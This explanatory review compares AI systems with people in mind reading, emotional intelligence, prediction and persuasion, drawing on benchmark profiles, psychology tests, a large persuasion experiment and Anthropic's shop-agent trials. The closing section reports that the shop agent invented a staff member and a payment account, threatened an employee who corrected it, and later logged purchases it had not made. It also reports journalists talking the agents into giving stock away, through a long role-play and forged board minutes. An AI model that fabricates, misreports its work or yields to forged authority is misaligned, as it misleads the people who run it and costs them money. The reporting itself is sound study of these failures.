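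For programming, METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mineault and colleagues report that this length grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a 240-fold increase. In the human data they use, people succeeded on half of the 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of the 16-hour ones. Mythos therefore appears to be well ahead of the people who tried the long tasks, although some of them may have given up for lack of patience rather than ability.

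Mineault and colleagues are more interested in how success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, then a task ten times longer than its 50% length would defeat it 999 times in 1,000. They fit the curves with this formula, where t is the length of the task and t₅₀ is the length at which success is 50%:

share completed = 0.5^((t / t₅₀)^k)

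A constant risk of failure corresponds to k = 1. The estimates of k are about 0.68 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.36 for people. At ten times the 50% length, these values imply success rates of about 4% for a model and 20% for people. The models' 50% length has grown enormously, but the shape of the curve hasn't changed much. Mineault and colleagues suspect that people recover from their mistakes more often, by noticing that a plan is failing and trying another. Even within programming, then, a model can be far above the human level on one measure and still have a weakness on another.

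### Tests borrowed from human psychology

A profile built from separate benchmarks leaves out any ability those benchmarks don't test. Two groups have instead started from theories of human ability and assessed AI systems on each part.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a system that matches the educated adult on all of them scores 100%.

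| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
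| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for these two models, although OpenAI has released several since GPT-5. The totals are therefore out of date, but the pattern is still informative. GPT-5's weakest ability is storing new long-term memories, for which it scores zero. This is not a social ability, but lacking it has social consequences, since someone who forgets every conversation will find it hard to know a colleague well.

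The scale cannot measure far-superhuman mathematics, because full marks mean the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already gets the full 10%, and a later model that proved new theorems would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to measure human-level AI, not an AI that combines the skills of all experts.

Social understanding is even harder to find in the table. Theory of mind is one of five components of on-the-spot reasoning, along with deduction, induction, planning and adapting to feedback. The headline scores don't show which of the five GPT-5 lost three points on. Other parts of social ability appear elsewhere, with recognizing facial expressions under visual processing and some knowledge of psychology under general knowledge. Persuasion and negotiation are not included, so a system could score 100% and still be very bad at calming an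 angry customer.

Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists social cognition as one of ten faculties. Eight are building blocks, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several building blocks. Social cognition covers reading expressions and tone of voice, theory of mind, and social skills, including cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. This is close to the three parts of social understanding, although the framework includes prediction only as something that theory of mind makes possible.

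The proposed procedure is also stricter about the human comparison group. A representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would keep the questions private so that no model could have trained on the answers, and an outside party would check the results. The profile would then show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that scored above the median person on all ten faculties would outperform at least half the sample even on its weakest one.

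This design could show whether a system's social ability is near the human average, but not how far the system exceeds people in mathematics, because a percentile stops at 100 just as a clipped z-score stops at 3. Measuring that gap would require an expert sample and much harder questions.

The framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical profiles and score no real system. They report large gaps in the available tests of social cognition, attention, learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and they were working with academic researchers to fill them.

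### Is social cognition a strength or a deficit?

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), most of them at the University of Cambridge, profiled six models from Google and OpenAI. Social cognition scored near the top. They wanted to help employers decide which tasks to give to AI, and they reasoned that an overall benchmark score gives little idea of why a system fails.

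Prunty and colleagues began with 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much of each ability each of 19,535 questions demands, on a scale from 0 to 5. For example, recognizing that a crying child wanted the ice cream he has just dropped is a level 1 demand on theory of mind. The two models' ratings agreed more closely for theory of mind than for any other ability. Prunty and colleagues dropped two abilities for which the ratings did not agree and merged the rest into eight. Social cognition, for instance, combines theory of mind, empathy and the perception of emotions.

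A statistical model then estimated the ability levels that would best explain each system's right and wrong answers. If a system does well on demanding questions but starts to fail once they require much planning, the model assigns it a low level of planning ability. The averages across the six systems were as follows.

| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy on questions that require it |
|---|---|---|
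| Memory for facts | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Reasoning about causes and the uses of things | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (knowing that unseen things still exist) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The six systems had very similar profiles, despite coming from two companies and differing in overall ability. The most capable, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it reached 4.25 while the next best system reached 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language. If this pattern continues, AI systems may overcome their weakness in planning before their social abilities change.

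In the table, social cognition is well above reasoning about causes and objects, which appears to contradict the hypothesis. But the eight abilities do not include mathematics or programming, so the study never compares social skill with the abilities expected to be far ahead under the hypothesis. It also has no human baseline. Prunty and colleagues wrote the scale with a rough idea of how many adults would manage each level, but they do not claim that the levels match real proportions of people. They propose giving the same questions to human workers.

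Even the ranking of one ability above another is less certain than it looks. A level 4 demand on theory of mind is high for theory of mind, but Prunty and colleagues do not assume that it equals a level 4 demand on working memory. A more lenient scale for social questions would raise every system's social level even if the systems stayed the same. Most of the social questions were also easy. Of those that required any social cognition, 92% were at level 1 or 2, about 2% were at level 4, and none were at level 5. An estimate of 4.08 therefore depends heavily on roughly 160 hard questions.

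Prunty and colleagues tested their statistical method on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The method's estimates of social cognition correlated with the true values at 0.82. This shows that the method can recover a profile if real systems fit the model's assumptions, which they may not.

Mineault and colleagues count understanding people among AI's deficits. They argue that AI is weakest at what they call "cognitive dark matter", abilities that shape human behavior but leave few traces in training data. This is close to the earlier argument about what text leaves out, but they add that developers also fail to measure these abilities and so have little reason to improve them.

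To support this, they took the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.2 label the abilities each one tests. They sorted the abilities into three tiers borrowed from earlier work. Language comprehension is in the top tier, planning and logical reasoning are in the middle, and theory of mind, empathy and emotional intelligence are at the bottom. Nearly all the benchmarks test only abilities in the top two tiers. The two clear exceptions they name are ARC-AGI-2, which tests cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, a customer support simulation that tests social reasoning.

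The top tier is for abilities at which AI is good and the middle tier is for partial progress, but the bottom tier is labelled "rarely explored". A system may turn out to be quite good at an ability in that tier once researchers get round to studying it. The count of benchmarks shows a gap in what companies publish, but not how well the models would have done on the missing tests.

Mineault and colleagues also state that current models have trouble understanding people's minds and feelings. Their evidence includes cases in which chatbots gave tone-deaf or manipulative replies, or encouraged users to harm themselves. These cases are serious, but they don't clearly show a lack of ability. Successful manipulation requires some skill at reading people, and a system that encourages self-harm may have failed to detect the user's despair, or may have detected it and still replied in the way its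 training made most likely. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do.

The two papers address different things, so both could be right. Prunty and colleagues measured answers to written questions, many of them about characters in short stories, and compared the results with the same systems' other abilities. Mineault and colleagues discuss conduct in real conversations, where the relevant facts may emerge over weeks, and implicitly compare the systems with a sensible person. A student can pass an exam on family therapy and then say the wrong thing to a grieving parent. Prunty and colleagues themselves warn that a model may do well on theory-of-mind tests by matching patterns from its training data, and that the skill may not carry over to new situations.

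Neither paper shows where any system falls within the range of human social ability. That requires giving people and AI systems the same social tests, which several experiments have now done.

### Why correlated scores do not mean an even profile

In large statistical studies of benchmark scores, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, much as people's scores on different kinds of intelligence test tend to rise together. Psychologists call the shared part of the scores a general factor. If AI has one too, that might seem to rule out a lopsided profile, because a system brilliant at mathematics would also have to be brilliant at understanding people.

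A common way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. The researcher puts all the benchmarks on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum is called the first principal component. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), it accounts for 79.4% of the variation and is the only component that exceeds what random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models and 5 benchmarks, and cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models.

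The exact share depends on which models and tests are included, but the factor seems robust. There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That figure may be based on as few as five models, so it could easily be due to chance.

The trouble lies in what a correlation measures. Take three invented models and give each of them z-scores relative to people.

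| Invented model | Mathematics z | Social z | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Large | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation between mathematics and social understanding is 1, and a single factor explains all of the variation, but the two abilities rise at very different rates. The largest model is exactly at the human average in social understanding and ten standard deviations above it in mathematics, which is the profile in the hypothesis.

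The analysis does not show this because it compares the models only with each other, not with people. Before looking for a factor, the researcher takes each model's score on a benchmark, subtracts the models' average, and divides by the spread among the models. Adding 20 points to every model's social score, or halving the distances between those scores, would therefore leave the correlation unchanged.

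The factor may also partly reflect model size, since bigger models do better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the first component will largely be a proxy for size. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a primary school because both increase with age, but a child with an adult vocabulary may not have reached adult height. Likewise, abilities can be correlated across models without reaching human level together.

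Most of the tests in these analyses do not measure social understanding. The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Their common factor could be academic and technical ability, and social understanding may or may not be part of it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* itself treats the strong agreement between benchmarks as a limitation, because it suggests that many of them measure the same thing.

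Adding good social tests would make the analysis more useful. If social scores were nearly unrelated to the other scores, social ability could stay where it is while mathematics improved. If they were strongly related, that would support the view that abilities rise together, but it would not show how quickly each one rises, measured in human standard deviations. In the invented example, social understanding improves by a tenth of a human standard deviation for every standard deviation in mathematics. That rate determines whether an early AGI understands people at an ordinary human level or a superhuman one, and estimating it requires human scores on both kinds of test.

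## Experiments comparing AI systems with people in social understanding

Psychologists have spent decades writing tests of social ability for people, and researchers now give many of the same tests to language models. These experiments provide the human scores that most benchmark profiles lack, but they cover the three parts of social understanding unevenly. Researchers already had dozens of tests for mind reading. For influence, one very large experiment from 2026 compared AI systems with debating champions and professional fundraisers. The evidence on prediction is weaker, mainly because it lacks good comparisons with human forecasters.

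### Mind reading on standard tests

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the first character will look for it. The right answer is the original place, so the test-taker must set aside their own knowledge of where the object is.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave this test and four others to 250 people and three language models. About 50 people took each test, and the models took each one 15 times. The other tests covered irony, faux pas, hints (such as a friend's remark about the heat beside a closed window), and "strange stories" with complicated motives such as misdirection.

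| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level with people | Level | Level |
| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hints | Above | Level | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | Level | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Below | Above |

The faux pas results are misleading for both GPT-4 and LLaMA2. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The GPT models recognized that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, they usually replied that the story didn't say, which counts as wrong. When the experimenters asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so its low score came from excessive caution. The correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that assumes ignorance in every case gets full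 marks. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 had this bias, which would have inflated its score.

Another weakness of published tests is that a model may have trained on the questions and answers. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals. It had therefore not simply memorized the wording, though it might still have learned the type of puzzle. Earlier experimenters had found that GPT models failed after small changes to the false-belief story, such as making the container transparent. Strachan and colleagues confirmed those failures, then gave the altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. A model's mistake on an altered story therefore shows little about how it compares with people unless people have been tested on the same story.

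In their letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) respond to similar experiments by recommending the methods of animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting an animal with theory of mind. Prunty and colleagues give a similar warning about pattern matching.

Some tests are also hard for reasons largely unrelated to insight. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and adults follow nested mental states, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level. A sixth-level sentence might be that Ann hopes Ben suspects that Carol wants Dan to believe that Eve thinks Frank knows. People probably lose track of this because their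 working memory is limited, and friendships rarely require this skill.

AI has done much worse on other tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on harder theory-of-mind stories generated by an adversarial method, which searches for stories that models get wrong. Selecting stories this way would make any model look bad. Extra training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so the weakness was at least partly a lack of practice. The survey's other example is stronger evidence of a weakness, because even strong models did worse than people in role-played conversations. They had particular trouble understanding false beliefs, the skill on which all three models had matched people in the standard test.

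### Knowing what someone believes, and using it

People who know that a colleague hasn't heard some news usually take that into account when they act, but language models often fail to make this step. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A later version of the paper also tests GPT-5.

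| Model | Is Mary aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that GPT-4o consistently judged the characters as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although nobody had told him about the snake. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but worse than the older o1-preview, so newer models have not improved steadily.

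Gu and colleagues also collected human answers to 150 of the questions, and people's accuracy fell much less between the first question and the other two. Language models had written 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those for which three human annotators all accepted the proposed answers. This is one way the comparison favors people, because it removed stories about which people disagree. Even so, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed questions about stories they had helped write.

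The missing step is easy to supply. When the experimenters reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its score rose to 96.9% on behavior and 84.1% on judgment. With a further instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of, it averaged 97.1% across the three questions. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less. The model could apply its knowledge of other people's beliefs but often didn't do so unprompted. This is a serious flaw in a customer service assistant, but it offers little reassurance about a system that someone deliberately uses to influence people, because that person can add the instruction.

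Tests published in 2026 continue the move from stating beliefs to using them. *EnactToM* (2026) tests how agents use theory of mind while acting in an environment. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, choices that people converge on without communicating, as when two friends lose each other in a museum and both go to the entrance. None of the human comparisons described so far includes a model released in 2026, so the newest systems may have closed some of these gaps.

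### Emotional intelligence tests

AI systems compare better with people on multiple-choice tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3, take five such tests ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The last column below gives the models' z-scores relative to people.

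| Task | People | Models | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best way to handle someone's emotional problem | 52% | 78% | 3.7 |
| Name the emotion a situation would cause | 60% | 78% | 1.4 |
| Identify two mixed or successive emotions | 67% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Choose helpful thoughts when upset at work | 56% | 86% | 2.7 |
| Respond to a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% | 75% | 1.7 |

The average z-score for emotional intelligence is 2.1, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 2.29 on the AIME mathematics contest, but the two scores compare AI with different kinds of people. The mathematics contestants had talent and training in the subject, while the people in the emotional intelligence samples were mostly students and online workers who had not been selected for their social skills. The similar scores therefore do not show that AI is about as far ahead of people in emotional intelligence as in contest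 mathematics.

The human scores also came from the test creators' earlier validation studies. For another part of their project, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 467 new people online, who averaged 62% on the original tests, two of them in shortened form. The largest z-score in the table, 3.7, is particularly fragile because it relies on 112 Australian undergraduates who averaged 52% with a standard deviation of only 7 points. The new participants averaged 69% on the shortened version of that test, with a standard deviation of 14. Compared with them, the models' score of 78% would have a z-score of about 0.6, although the two versions don't contain the same questions.

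Multiple-choice tests make social problems easier, in a way that may favor AI. In one question, a colleague in tears tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him. In real life, nobody supplies the options, and the best one depends on the colleague. The test's correct answers come from a theory of conflict management. A model trained on psychology textbooks is well placed to pick the answer the theory favors, even if a different response would be better for this colleague.

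Schlegel and colleagues also cite some evidence from free writing, a study in which raters judged the older GPT-3.5's replies to patients in an online forum to be better and more empathetic than doctors' replies. This avoids the problem of ready-made options, but doctors answering strangers on a forum may be brief because they are short of time. The study also measured only how empathetic the replies seemed, and a long, warm reply can seem empathetic even if its writer hasn't understood the patient.

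### Predicting what people will do

The question about what Mary will do next is a small test of prediction, and GPT-5 got more than a third of such questions wrong. Gu and colleagues cite a related paper by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025). According to its title, language models assume people are more rational than they are. A system with both weaknesses would overestimate what people know and how well they reason, so it would repeatedly fail to predict ordinary mistakes.

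Predicting a group's average behavior is a different task, because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system to forecast the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. In a field experiment, researchers change something in a real setting, such as the wording of a charity's letter, and measure how people respond. The system was right 78% of the time. With that many experiments, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way.

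A score of 78% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. If 70% of published experiments found the effect their designers expected, a forecaster who always predicted that effect would score 70% without knowing anything about people. The model may also have been trained on articles reporting the results, just as an economist may have read them. A fair comparison would use unpublished experiments and give human forecasters the same descriptions as the model.

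Chen and colleagues report that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were particularly hard to forecast. In these cases, a forecaster most needs to understand people, and simple economic reasoning helps least. A forecaster may therefore have a good overall score but poor social foresight.

More recent work is optimistic about AI forecasting. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) whose title states that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute note concluding that AI has probably reached parity with superforecasters, the top performers in prediction tournaments, on a set of questions called ForecastBench. But forecasting public events draws on economic data, base rates and news as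 well as an understanding of people, so parity there doesn't show that a system could tell whether a particular employee is about to resign.

### Influencing people in conversation

The evidence on influence is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

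In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Their chat partner was either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the experimenters did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the average shift in opinion relative to this group.

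| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a tournament | 87 | 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

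The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, and the best persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win £1,000.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their 1.0-point improvement could be due to chance. The table's last figure compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment. Before coaching, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points on the same measure.

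Even the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new persuader from the tournament group would have a 0.09% chance of exceeding the AI. If persuasive ability in that group follows a bell curve, AI is about 3.1 standard deviations above the group's average. The group had itself outperformed ordinary people.

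#### Facts in bulk

The AI's advantage depended on speed and volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about the length of the debaters'. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

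The number of factual claims appears to explain most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost unable to tell which partners were misleading them.

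The restricted AI still used more than twice as many claims as the debaters it tied with. Coaching raised the debaters' use of claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to four and a half. The debaters may have chosen claims that suited the listener, or each additional claim may add less than the one before.

The AI's greater persuasiveness may not have required insight into the listener. The experimenters had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones. If paying attention to the listener doesn't help people in this task, the task is a poor test of how well an AI understands its listener.

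#### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured behavior. After a chat with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

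Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings are the experiment's closest measure of social insight, but they may reflect a general good impression. Participants rated the AI higher on every persuasion technique in the questionnaire, which suggests that those who felt convinced tended to rate everything highly. The stakes were also very low, since giving away 21 pence of a bonus is a much smaller decision than changing a will.

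Most of the influence faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to control someone, though the experiments did not test the effect of many conversations.

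### Faces, voices and long acquaintance

All these comparisons used only text, so they left out much of what people rely on to understand each other. Schlegel and colleagues omitted one test's section on recognizing emotions from nonverbal cues and used only its sections with written situations. According to a review they cite, automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text is on a par with people's. But that is little evidence of whether a general AI system can notice a forced smile and then choose a better reply.

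The lack of a face and voice may also have held back the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and others in which high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings make it less likely that the AI's lead would disappear on a video call. The result might still be different in a courtroom or a tense negotiation, where a speaker's standing and personal rapport count for more.

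Long relationships are a bigger gap in these experiments. The persuaders and their listeners were strangers, but people also take advice from friends, relatives and doctors they have known for years. A sister knows which arguments have failed before and which subjects to avoid. No experiment described here gave an AI and a human months to get to know someone and then compared how well each understood that person. Such an experiment would also test memory, GPT-5's weakest ability in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

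Volunteers in these studies also agreed to pay attention. Outside an experiment, someone who receives a 294-word argument within a second can close the window. Some rules made the task harder for the human persuaders, who couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested.

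### Which people AI matches

The answer depends on the part of social understanding and on the opponents.

| Task | People in the comparison | AI's level |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests of beliefs, hints and irony (GPT-4) | Ordinary adults | Level or above |
| Multiple-choice emotional intelligence tests (six models) | Mostly students and online workers | Above |
| Using a character's beliefs without a reminder (GPT-5) | Ordinary adults | Below |
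| Forecasting field experiments | None | Unknown |
| Changing opinions by text | Laypeople, canvassers, elite debaters | Above |
| Changing opinions at human speed and length | Coached elite debaters | Level |
| Raising small donations by text | Professional canvassers | Above |
| Understanding someone in person or over months | None | Unknown |

The hypothesis places an early AGI between the typical adult and the competent professional in social understanding. Current systems have already passed that range in influencing people by text. Even the restricted AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which puts it at the top of that range or above it. In tests of mind reading, models score anywhere from below ordinary adults to well above them, depending on whether the task requires applying knowledge or only choosing an answer. The people in those tests were students, online workers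 and other volunteers. The tests have not yet included therapists, interviewers or hostage negotiators, who read people for a living.

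## Observations of AI agents dealing with people in real settings

AI agents are language models that use tools and act over many steps without a person approving each one. Since 2025, several companies and one government body have let them deal with people who have aims of their own. Some of these people, such as customers who want a free snack, have more to gain by tricking the system than volunteers in an experiment usually do. Most of the results are anecdotes with a few numbers, but they include failures that a questionnaire would be unlikely to reveal.

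### A shop that gave away its stock

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, order stock and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

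Customers soon found that they could talk prices down. Claudius handed out numerous discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. An employee's joking request had started a craze for metal cubes. Claudius priced them without checking what they cost, and a large order of cubes priced below cost caused the steepest drop in the business's value.

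Claudius also made mistakes that helped nobody. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At the end of March it reported a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. A theory-of-mind test would not have caught this, because the agent got the facts wrong before it misjudged anyone's feelings.

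Claudius did better later in the year. In a December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and that the business had spread to New York and London. Anthropic had switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but it had also provided software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost, better web access, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts those checks among the most effective changes. Its staff had also begun to tire of haggling. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much the newer models contributed.

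Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite this manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

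### Seventy journalists and a forged letter

People outside Anthropic pushed the agent harder. In November 2025 the company lent the vending machine run by its AI to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, with $1,000 to start and a limit of $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern of the *Journal* writes, in an account republished by To Vima, that Sonnet 3.7 stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them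 away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week the newspaper got the version with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent. It refused price cuts and special requests at first, but then a journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended the executive's authority and all for-profit sales. After some discussion the two agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so it lost track of its goals. An Anthropic manager added that this model had fewer safeguards than the one customers use.

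Standard tests, such as false-belief questions, don't include people who forge documents to deceive the test-taker or argue with it over 140 messages. However, no human shopkeeper ran the same fridge among the same journalists, so the losses don't show whether the agent did better or worse than a person would have.

By June 2026, Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that the vending machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to trick a newer agent. It refused to buy them firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead. This looks like progress since the forged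 minutes, but the first Claudius had also refused requests for sensitive goods while giving away chips. The new agent mainly struggled with bookkeeping. When it had to handle dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the event.

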